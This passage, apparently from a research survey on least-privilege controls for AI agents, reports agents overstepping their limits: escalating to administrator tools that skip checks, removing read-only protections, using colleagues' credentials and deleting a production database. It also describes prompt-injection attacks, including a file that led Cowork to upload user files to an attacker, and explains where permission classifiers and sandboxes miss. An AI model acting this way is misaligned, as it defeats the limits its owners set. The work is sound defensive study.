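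Many people avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up with more authority than a moderately broad grant would have given it.

Software could learn from past approvals and stop asking, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or hurry rather than trust. The software would then learn to grant permissions that the user had approved without much thought. Users could also approve a plan once instead of approving each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. This works well for Task 2. In Task 3, the approved plan would mention only `site`, so the agent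 would have to ask the user to approve a new one.

### When a classifier decides

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. How closely the software examines an action depends on what the action could do:

- Tools that only read, such as file search, run without a check, and so do commands that a user's narrow rule already allows.
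- Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
- Shell commands, web requests, external tools and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a separate language model.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and text planted in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate scan checks tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

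After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in a person. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Simulated data theft missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
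| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, as the PocketOS agent did. Blocking four harmless actions in every 1,000 reduces the agent's autonomy only slightly, especially since it can usually find another way. The 17% miss rate is more worrying but less certain, because it is based on only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

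In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to a force push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Later results were better. The August version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers had seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. However, Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned these tests. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands is also easy to outperform. In its March article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step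 backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Auto mode has a particular difficulty with Task 3 because the classifier isn't shown the build log, where the name `payments` appears. Hiding the log protects the classifier from planted text, but it also removes the evidence that the repair needs `payments`. Anthropic accepts the same limitation in a similar case, where the classifier can't determine whether an agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up.

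Auto mode also doesn't change the agent's credentials. The classifier can block a call, but a dangerous call that it misses runs with all the authority the agent holds. For the coding assistant, that is the user's token for all 50 repositories. A just-in-time credential for one repository would limit the damage from a missed call.

### Free action inside a sandbox

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions by letting the agent act freely inside a boundary and requiring a grant to cross it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox, where the agent can change files in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits on every program that the agent's commands start. If the agent tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user receives a notice and can allow or refuse access.

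The file limit and the network limit depend on each other. An agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can change any file could alter the system to escape the network limit.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a session that used to produce 100 prompts would now produce 16. This gives the agent much more autonomy, and people may examine 16 requests more carefully than 100, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of their decisions.

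A permission can allow more than intended. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, needs Anthropic's API to function, so its network filter allowed connections to it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could supply hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means allowing every function available there, and added an intermediary that accepts only the session's own token.

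The coding assistant has the same problem. All 50 repositories share GitHub's address, so a sandbox that permits GitHub doesn't separate `site` from `payments`. The web version of Claude Code handles this with an intermediary outside the sandbox, which holds the real GitHub credential and checks details such as which branch the agent is pushing to. A similar intermediary could let the assistant work freely in `site` and require a grant before it accesses `payments`.

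### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to let software approve most just-in-time grants automatically, while limiting how much authority an agent can hold and for how long. Their design, *elastic least privilege*, sets three limits for the coding assistant:

| | Meaning | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *Baseline* | What the agent holds at rest | Reading issues in two public repositories |
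| *Envelope* | The most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy | Reading and writing the contents of all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| *Ceiling* | What no request can obtain | Deletion, administrative changes and one dangerous combination |

It is dangerous for an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things, and Meta's "Rule of Two" forbids this. In the example, the public issues are untrusted input, the private code is sensitive data, and writing to a public repository is a way to send data out.

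The agent receives any permission beyond the baseline as a *lease*, a grant with a time limit. Each lease covers one kind of operation on one resource and has a *power*, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A lease can last at most 60 minutes divided by its power, so a read lease lasts up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20.

Leases cost units from a budget for as long as the agent holds them. In the basic version,

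cost per minute = s × total power held above the baseline,

where s is a multiplier that rises as the session approaches the forbidden combination. If the session has k of the three properties, s = 1 / (1 − k/3). This gives 1 with none of them, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. The formula would give an infinite cost for all three, and the system simply refuses the request. Parkinson and colleagues also multiply the cost of each lease by a factor that rises with recent requests, so that a burst of them quickly becomes expensive.

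The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. If it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. Let e(t) be the power held above the baseline at time t, b<sub>0</sub> the starting budget, r the refill per minute, and Δ the total of any top-ups that the owner approves. Over T minutes,

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b<sub>0</sub> + rT + Δ,

or in words, power held over time cannot exceed the starting budget plus the refill plus approved top-ups. The proof is short. No multiplier is below 1, so each minute costs at least as many units as the power held, and the agent can't spend units that it never had.

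An agent that starts with 600 units and gains 5 a minute can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in one hour without top-ups. That is enough for read access to 15 repositories for the whole hour. By the same weights, permanent read and write access to all 50 would use 50 × (1 + 3) × 60 = 12,000 units an hour. If the session contains both untrusted text and private data throughout, the multiplier of 3 reduces the limit to 300.

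### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with two simulated tasks. They chose the numbers to make the design's behaviour easy to see, so the results show how its rules work together but not how a real agent would behave.

In the build fix, the failing project is a public repository. The agent takes read access while it looks for the fault, adds write access when it is ready to fix it, and releases both when it finishes.

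| Time | Access held | Units per minute | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 40–46 | Read | 1.5 | 9 |
| Minutes 46–52 | Read and write | 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

Taking both read and write access at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 12 units a minute, or 240 in total, and kept write access open more than three times as long. The table lists a rate of 14 because requesting write access separately raises the price slightly. The saving comes from a planner that waits to request write access and gives it back early. Whether language models would do this is an open question.

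The attack begins when the agent summarises public issues, one of which contains an instruction to gather the user's private code and make it public. From minute 92, the agent asks to read another private repository every minute. The growing number of leases and the penalty for repeated requests raise the cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. At minute 96, the agent tries to open a pull request on the public repository. The system refuses because the session already contains untrusted input and private data, and it forbids combining both with a public channel.

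At minute 100, the budget is too small for a ninth repository. The owner receives a single question, which eventually covers 22 private repositories that the agent requested while it was supposed to be summarizing issues. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses its eight leases. At minute 125, the agent tries again to open a pull request. The system again refuses because the private code may still be in the agent's context.

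The ceiling prevented the publication and would have done so with any budget. The budget limited the agent to eight private repositories, with access to each lasting 11 to 18 minutes. That's an improvement on indefinite access to 48 repositories, but a single repository can contain everything an attacker wants.

Under these rules the assistant could finish some versions of Task 3 unattended. If `site` and `payments` are both private, the envelope includes them, and the assistant could lease read access to both and write access to `payments` without asking anyone. These leases have a combined power of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and would use 15 units a minute before any penalty for repeated requests, which a full budget could support for the longest write lease. But the same leases would be granted if an attacker had planted the name `payments` in the build log. The ceiling would stop the assistant from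 publishing the code, but not from making a harmful change to `payments`.

If `site` is public, the ceiling also blocks the legitimate repair. Once the assistant has read untrusted issues and the private code in `payments`, it can no longer write to `site` in that session, so the owner would have to approve an exception.

### Prices for people

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of charging for risky access to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed risk tokens for intelligence staff, with one token representing a day's electronic access to one document by an average person with "Secret" clearance. Later designs let employees trade tokens in a market or gave them periodic risk budgets. The most complete design was budget-aware role-based access control, in which powerful roles used up more of a user's budget and users could not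 obtain combinations of roles that separation of duty forbade.

These schemes made users decide how much to spend on every task, which is tiresome, and people might use up a budget just before it expired. The designers also relied on users to save their budgets, since someone who spent quickly was more likely to face an audit.

Software can compare charges at every step without getting tired, and its budget can refill continuously. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the system has to enforce the budget. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their limit on power over time restates the one in budget-aware role-based access control. Any budget that charges for the power an agent holds would impose the same limit. The multipliers and visible charges only influence what the agent spends its budget on.

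### What a time limit leaves open

Small permissions approved one at a time can be dangerous in combination. In Xu's test, choosing the narrowest grant at each step usually led to the smallest set of permissions for the whole workflow, but even a minimal set can include both reading private code and writing to a public repository. A person who approves the two requests an hour apart may not connect them. Elastic least privilege avoids this within a session by checking each request against all the permissions the agent has held since the session began.

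It is harder to keep an agent from accumulating authority across tasks. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, Parkinson and colleagues would have the system propose adding it to the baseline, so that routine work no longer uses up the budget. They require the owner's approval, but warn that additions that each look reasonable can still add up to too much authority.

Information also stays in the model's context after the lease that gave access to it ends, so Parkinson and colleagues keep the "sensitive data" mark on a session until the software has discarded that context. This obstructs legitimate work, such as moving a private feature into a public project. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent has to read the same private code again, so the owner must approve an exception or use a trusted process to clean the material first.

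A leak can take seconds, as the PocketOS deletion did, but even the shortest credential in AWS's recommended range lasts 15 minutes. Revocation also takes time to reach every service, and requests already under way may finish first. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use.

All these limits depend on every route to a resource passing through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding assumption in their design. The token that the PocketOS agent found would not have counted against the budget, because no issuer would have had a record that the agent held it.

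### Calls that return new authority

An agent can also gain authority through a call it was allowed to make. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of a task that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The agent pays the correct amount and the provider delivers a machine, but it comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Every check on the purchase passes, although nobody decided to give the agent those powers.

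A spending limit can't prevent this, because some resources are free. An agent allowed to run only one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. Refunding a purchase also doesn't necessarily cancel the credential that came with it.

Zhu and Wang therefore treat receiving a resource and being allowed to use it as separate decisions. If the coding assistant orders a cloud machine to test a fix, their system sends the order but keeps whatever comes back in a vault that the assistant can't reach. The system then checks with the provider what the machine can do. It lets the assistant use the machine only after comparing those capabilities with the task's limits and with everything the task already holds. Even then, the assistant works through a handle that never reveals the credential. AWS already makes a similar distinction in one case by separating permission to launch a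 machine from permission to attach a particular role to it.

In scripted tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, with software containers, the two legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. The tests check that the system follows its rules. Its safety proofs require providers to report accurately what a resource can do. If a provider gives the credential straight to the agent, the vault is useless without another gateway between them.

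Someone must also set the limits before the new resource arrives. This may be easy for a test machine, which rarely needs more than the code under test and a few outside packages. But if an agent orders an unfamiliar service halfway through a task, its owner may know no more about what that service should be allowed to do than the user knew about `payments`.

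## Do agents choose the less powerful tool when it is enough?

Most ways of limiting an agent still leave it some choice. A repair role lets the coding assistant write to any of 50 repositories, and elastic least privilege lets it request any lease inside its envelope. How much of that authority the assistant uses depends partly on its own restraint. Suppose that in Task 2 it is allowed to update `shop` with either an ordinary tool that runs the usual checks or an administrator's tool that skips them. If the ordinary tool times out, only the planner's judgement keeps the assistant from trying the administrator's tool.

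Restraint also matters when the agent has to ask for access. Claude Code users approved more than 90% of permission prompts, so an agent that asks for more than it needs will usually get it.

### Three ordinary tools and three powerful ones

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose a less powerful tool when it is enough. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent receives a task and six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a more powerful one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this for every scenario.

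The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but the second call succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately. An agent shows *premature escalation* if, within five turns, it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tried an ordinary enrolment tool and received an error with an instruction to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although it had not yet tried two other ordinary tools.

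Six of the eleven models in the main test escalated prematurely in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. In only 5 scenarios it chose a powerful tool first, in 13 it did so after one ordinary tool failed, and in 35 it did so after two failed. At most 526 runs could have reached two failures, so the rate rose from 0.9% at the first choice to at least 6.7% after two failures.

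Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to act on more users or resources than the task required. Qwen3-8B chose the more powerful tool in 87.1% of scenarios where that tool bypassed a check, compared with 37.4% of those where it affected more users or resources.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to choose a less powerful tool when that tool is enough. Yang and colleagues tested an existing safety training method on two models. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of premature escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of premature escalation fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

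### Labelling tools by their power

A planner can't prefer the least powerful tool if it doesn't know which one that is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions:

- no extra information
- an instruction to follow least privilege and, after a failure, to retry or use another tool at the same level
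- a label on each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10"
- both the instruction and the privilege labels
- an irrelevant label in the same format, giving the tool's typical response time

The costs were only information, whereas elastic least privilege enforces its costs through a budget.

Privilege labels alone reduced premature escalation by 3.3 to 19.3 percentage points on seven of the eight models. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, started at 1.5% and showed no measurable change. The irrelevant labels didn't significantly reduce escalation on any model and significantly increased it on two. The improvement therefore came from the information about privilege, not from extra text in the tool descriptions.

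The largest reduction was on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. But its full results show that the labels mostly delayed escalation:

| Qwen3.5-397B | Escalated prematurely | Escalated after trying all ordinary tools | Finished with ordinary tools only | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
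| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Instruction and labels | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

ToolPrivBench's main measure excludes any escalation to a more powerful tool that happens after the agent has tried every ordinary tool, even though each of those tools would have worked on a second attempt. With labels alone, premature escalation fell by 19.3 points, but later escalation rose by 15.1 points.

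For example, in one scenario Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without extra information, it tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels showing which tools were less powerful, it tried all three ordinary tools once each, then used the same powerful tool. When it also had the instruction, which recommended retrying, it tried the first ordinary tool again, and the retry succeeded.

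The combination raised safe completion, meaning tasks finished without a powerful tool, more for Qwen3.5-397B than for any other model, but Qwen still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with the combination.

An agent that rarely escalates can also be less autonomous. Without extra information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safer than using an administrator's tool, but an unattended agent could have finished the work by retrying. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%.

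Labels also have to come from a source that an attacker can't alter, because a model may follow a wrong label. An attacker who controls a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look safe. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the label values with random numbers, and the labels kept most of their effect, which suggests that labels can still work with some accidental errors.

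### When the broader tool is easier to use

Agents also choose more power than they need when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. In one test, the models had to choose a skill, which is a package of instructions and tools. In the other, they were given a suitable skill and had to choose tools within its limits.

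The broader options were often more convenient. For example, the narrow tool for counting the messages in a mail folder needs the names of the folder and the account, while a tool that summarises the whole inbox needs no details.

The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of requests when choosing skills and on 45.2–66.6% when choosing tools. When a broader tool needed fewer details, the failure rate was 75.0–97.8%. The skill documents stated their limits in plain language, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models treated those limits as advice.

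These rates partly reflect strict scoring. In the tool test, any tool outside the reference answer counted as excess power, and empty or unreadable answers counted as failures. Empty or unreadable answers made up 14.6 percentage points of GPT-5.5's 62.5% failure rate. No model matched the reference answer on more than 2.2% of shopping requests, so the expected answers may have been hard to infer from the documentation.

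The prompt for choosing skills also didn't ask the models to prefer the narrowest skill. When Xu told models to take the least authority, they almost always picked a minimal grant. Xu's task was easier because every option on the list was sufficient, but the contrast suggests that models are better at choosing less authority when asked to.

### Training a model to prefer less power

Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen3 models to show more restraint. The models first learned from 1,994 examples of good tool choices, then practised in a simulator. Leaving out small adjustments for length and efficiency, the rewards were:

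| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Used a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one | 0.3 |
| Used a powerful tool earlier | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Premature escalation by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0% after training. The trained Qwen3-4B had a rate of 39.7%, and a version of that model that reasons before acting had a rate of 18.9%. All three models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

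This is a substantial improvement, but in both the simulator and the benchmark, an ordinary tool failed once and then worked. The models may have learned that a second attempt usually succeeds, which would help less with a real service that stays down for an hour.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* provides evidence on how well such training transfers. It trained a small model on 1,500 of its own tasks, using the six scales of excess authority. On held-out tasks from the same project, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, but on ToolPrivBench, premature escalation hardly changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%.

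The model improved on ToolPrivBench only after training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark. Premature escalation then fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with an instruction to follow least privilege. Needing training tasks similar to the test is a problem for a general-purpose agent, which will often face tasks unlike those it trained on.

### Evidence from newer models

ToolPrivBench and FORTIS used simulated tools, and their designers decided which options counted as more powerful. Real permissions often can't be ranked so neatly, as Xu found in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues. Newer models have since replaced the ones both benchmarks tested, and studies of these newer models measure related behaviour in different ways.

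Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro by continuing 100 real coding sessions, with a language model playing the user and simulating tool results. In one situation, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. The agent removed or worked around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model.

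An agent could reasonably mistake a read-only setting for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against changing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never bypassed the protection, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions. Agents used a colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 sessions in 100, but in some sessions the agent never came across the credential.

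Agents tried to break rules less often in another test. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, with their permission prompts switched off. Three of the four faced temptations such as a forbidden address or a destructive shortcut. In 90 runs behind software designed to block forbidden requests, agents made such requests in five, all involving OpenCode, an open-source agent, running a DeepSeek model. The software stopped all of these requests.

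Three of the five attempts happened without a written rules file and two with one, too few to tell whether the file made a difference. Dhuri concludes that a rules file acts as advice, while the blocking software determines what the agent can reach.

How clearly the user states the limits also matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of harmless tasks in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. Without that statement, it took them in 17.1% of cases. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four agents asked to tidy a folder deleted an old backup of credentials along with the rubbish.

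A user who doesn't know what a task involves can't always state its limits this clearly. In Task 3, an instruction to work only in `site` would exclude the repository that contains the fault.

Developers also report that the problem persists. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

### Restraint alongside enforcement

An agent that prefers less powerful tools is less likely to use excess authority by mistake, but the damage it could do with that authority is just as great. Even a small error rate can also make a mistake likely over many decisions. If an agent chose excess power in 1% of decisions and the errors were independent, the probability of its doing so at least once in 100 decisions would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

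Agents also can't be relied on to choose the less powerful tool during an attack. ToolPrivBench measures what agents do after ordinary errors, when nobody is trying to manipulate them. An attacker could plant an instruction telling the coding assistant that the administrator's tool is the approved way to repair `shop`. The attacker is trying to mislead the same planner that has to resist the instruction, so a separate check must be able to block the call.

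When someone knows that the ordinary tools are enough, removing the powerful ones is more reliable than training or instructing the agent not to use them. In ToolPrivBench, this would eliminate escalation and every task would still be possible. Restraint is more useful when nobody knows in advance whether a task will need the more powerful tools, but ToolPrivBench doesn't cover this case because its tasks never require escalation. An agent that never sought more authority could get a perfect score for restraint and still give up on Task 3 when it should have asked for access to `payments`.

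Restraint can also make enforcement less disruptive. An assistant that retries an ordinary tool before requesting a stronger one interrupts its owner less often, and under elastic least privilege it uses less of its budget. However, Parkinson and colleagues tested privilege labels without any enforced limit, so it is unclear how much labels would help an agent when the authority it holds also counts against a budget.

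## What damage can an agent do with only the permissions its task needs?

An agent that holds exactly the permissions its task needs can still cause serious harm. Suppose that in Task 3 `site` is public and `payments` is private, and the build fails because `site` no longer matches a recent change in `payments`. The repair requires reading `payments` and writing to `site`, so the user grants the assistant only those two permissions. If an attacker plants an instruction in the build log to paste the code of `payments` into `site`, and the assistant follows it, both calls are permitted and the private code becomes public.

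Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it out, but GitHub can't enforce that distinction here. It checks whether the assistant may read `payments` and whether the assistant may write to `site`, but not whether the text written to `site` came from `payments`.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The GitHub server in the 2025 demonstration combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving any agent all three. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read, because everything reaches them as one sequence of text. An attacker can therefore plant instructions that make the agent send out private data. Willison lists more than a dozen products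 in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way the data got out. No vendor can do that for users who combine tools from several suppliers, and even loading an image from a web address can carry data out.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misuse their permissions under attack. Its test system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. The researchers gave four models ordinary requests and inserted malicious ones, each with a plausible reason. On average, 84.8% of the attacks succeeded.

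The attack success rate was 90.55% for agents that chose each step as they went and 79.05% for agents that wrote a plan first. Agents could still depart from their plans, and planning didn't help DeepSeek-v3 at all. GrantBox tested older models, such as GPT-5, without any added defence. The wording of an attack also matters a great deal. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now resist AgentDojo's standard injections without added defences.

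### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision. The rule applies even to a planted instruction to delete a database, which would send no data out, because it covers changes as well as communication.

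| Task | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes or outside communication | May run unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the issues in public `game` | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Repair private `shop`, reading only text written by staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repair public `site` using private `payments` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer customers' emails from their account records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

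The rule therefore blocks much of the work people want from an unattended agent. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. In Meta's example, a fast internal coding agent complies by filtering everything it reads by author. A coding assistant with that filter could not read public issues or most outside documentation.

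An agent can sometimes change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can research a problem on the web, then switch off outside communication before it opens internal systems. This doesn't help with `site`, because the public write comes last.

An agent with only two of the properties can also do serious damage. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database without an attacker's involvement, so an agent that followed the rule could have done the same. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

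The rule depends on what a session contains, not what goes into each call, so it doesn't distinguish a one-line fix to `site` from a complete copy of `payments`. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their session-long ceiling, which enforces the Rule of Two, only approximates a record of where information has gone.

### One payment through CaMeL

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and checks them when the data reaches a tool. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines such labels with a plan that untrusted text can't change. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts of CaMeL and extends it.

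In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The current payment is 1,100, and the notice announces an increase of 100.

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the notice. It writes a short program that reads the notice, finds the rise, looks up the scheduled payments and updates the rent.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reads the notice, it labels the text with its source and with who may read it.
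3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, extracts the number 100. The number keeps the notice's label.
4. The interpreter adds 100 to 1,100. The result, 1,200, carries the labels of both numbers.
5. Before the update, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

In AgentDojo, the notice contains a planted instruction to redirect the user's Spotify payment to an attacker. The instruction can't add that call because the program is already written. It could still make the quarantined model report a rise of 10,000, so CaMeL also has to check the label on the amount.

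The same labels could protect private code. The label on text from `payments` would list only the company's staff as readers, and a policy could block writing that text to a public repository. But any fix the quarantined model wrote after reading `payments` would carry the same label, even if it revealed nothing private, so a legitimate fix would need an exception too.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also calls the drop in completed tasks comparatively modest.

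Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured a larger loss with one model. CaMeL lowered the completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 77.3% to 73.2% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In their tests, CaMeL also blocked the correct rent update, probably because the new amount depended on a file that an outsider could have written.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

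A plan written from the request alone suits some tasks much better than others. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make this precise. Let D be the possible states of the data, and S(d) the sequences of tool calls and answers that complete the task when the data is d. A task is *data independent* if

⋂<sub>d ∈ D</sub> S(d) ≠ ∅,

or in words, if at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not data independent, and neither is Task 3. CaMeL's program could include a step that reads whichever repository the build log names, but it can't anticipate every repair that might follow. The label on the repository's name would also show that it came from an untrusted log.

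Fides, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its steps as it works. If a tool result would make the label on the model's context more restrictive, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can query a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the quarantined model's output must follow a fixed format, such as yes or no.

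With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a later planner that can see the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals.

An agent can still get stuck, because labels only ever become stricter. If R is the set of people who may read the agent's context and t is how far the system trusts it, reading data with the label (R′, t′) changes the context's label to

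(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Once the assistant has read an untrusted log, nothing it reads later can restore the trust. Every later action that requires a trusted context will fail. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading can't clear such a block. Their system, APPA, responds to a refusal by listing what could clear it:

- approval of that exact call, which can't be reused
- a trusted program that removes the sensitive or untrusted part of the data
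- a missing earlier step, where the rules require one
- a disposable *child branch* that does the risky reading separately

A child branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. It reads the untrusted text and can return only values in a preset format, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list. APPA then discards the child's context. In Task 3, a child could read the build log and return one of the 50 repository names. Planted text could make it return the wrong name but could not pass an instruction to the main agent. If the owner's policy accepted the name, the main agent could read `payments` and ask for approval of one exact change to `site`, whereas an ordinary label system would have left it unable to continue.

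No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Many of those completions depended on APPA's recovery features. On simulated company workflows, one model completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the list of remedies.

Two versions of Fides completed only 36–46% of the same workflows and let 26–35% of attacks through. This is weak evidence against Fides because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Fides policies themselves and left out several rules that the workflows tested.

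### Limits that follow the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *permission laundering* for permitted tool calls that combine into a forbidden result. In the paper's example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, adds public industry figures, summarises everything and emails the summary. Each call is allowed, but salary information leaves the company.

ChainCaps gives every piece of data a set of destinations it may still reach. When tool t turns the inputs x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>k</sub> into an output y, the output's destinations are

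B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ B(x<sub>k</sub>),

or in words, only those that the tool and every input allow. If salaries may appear on the user's screen but not in outgoing email, the same is true of any summary that uses them. This works like the attenuation rule for delegated permissions, but it limits the data instead of the agent holding it.

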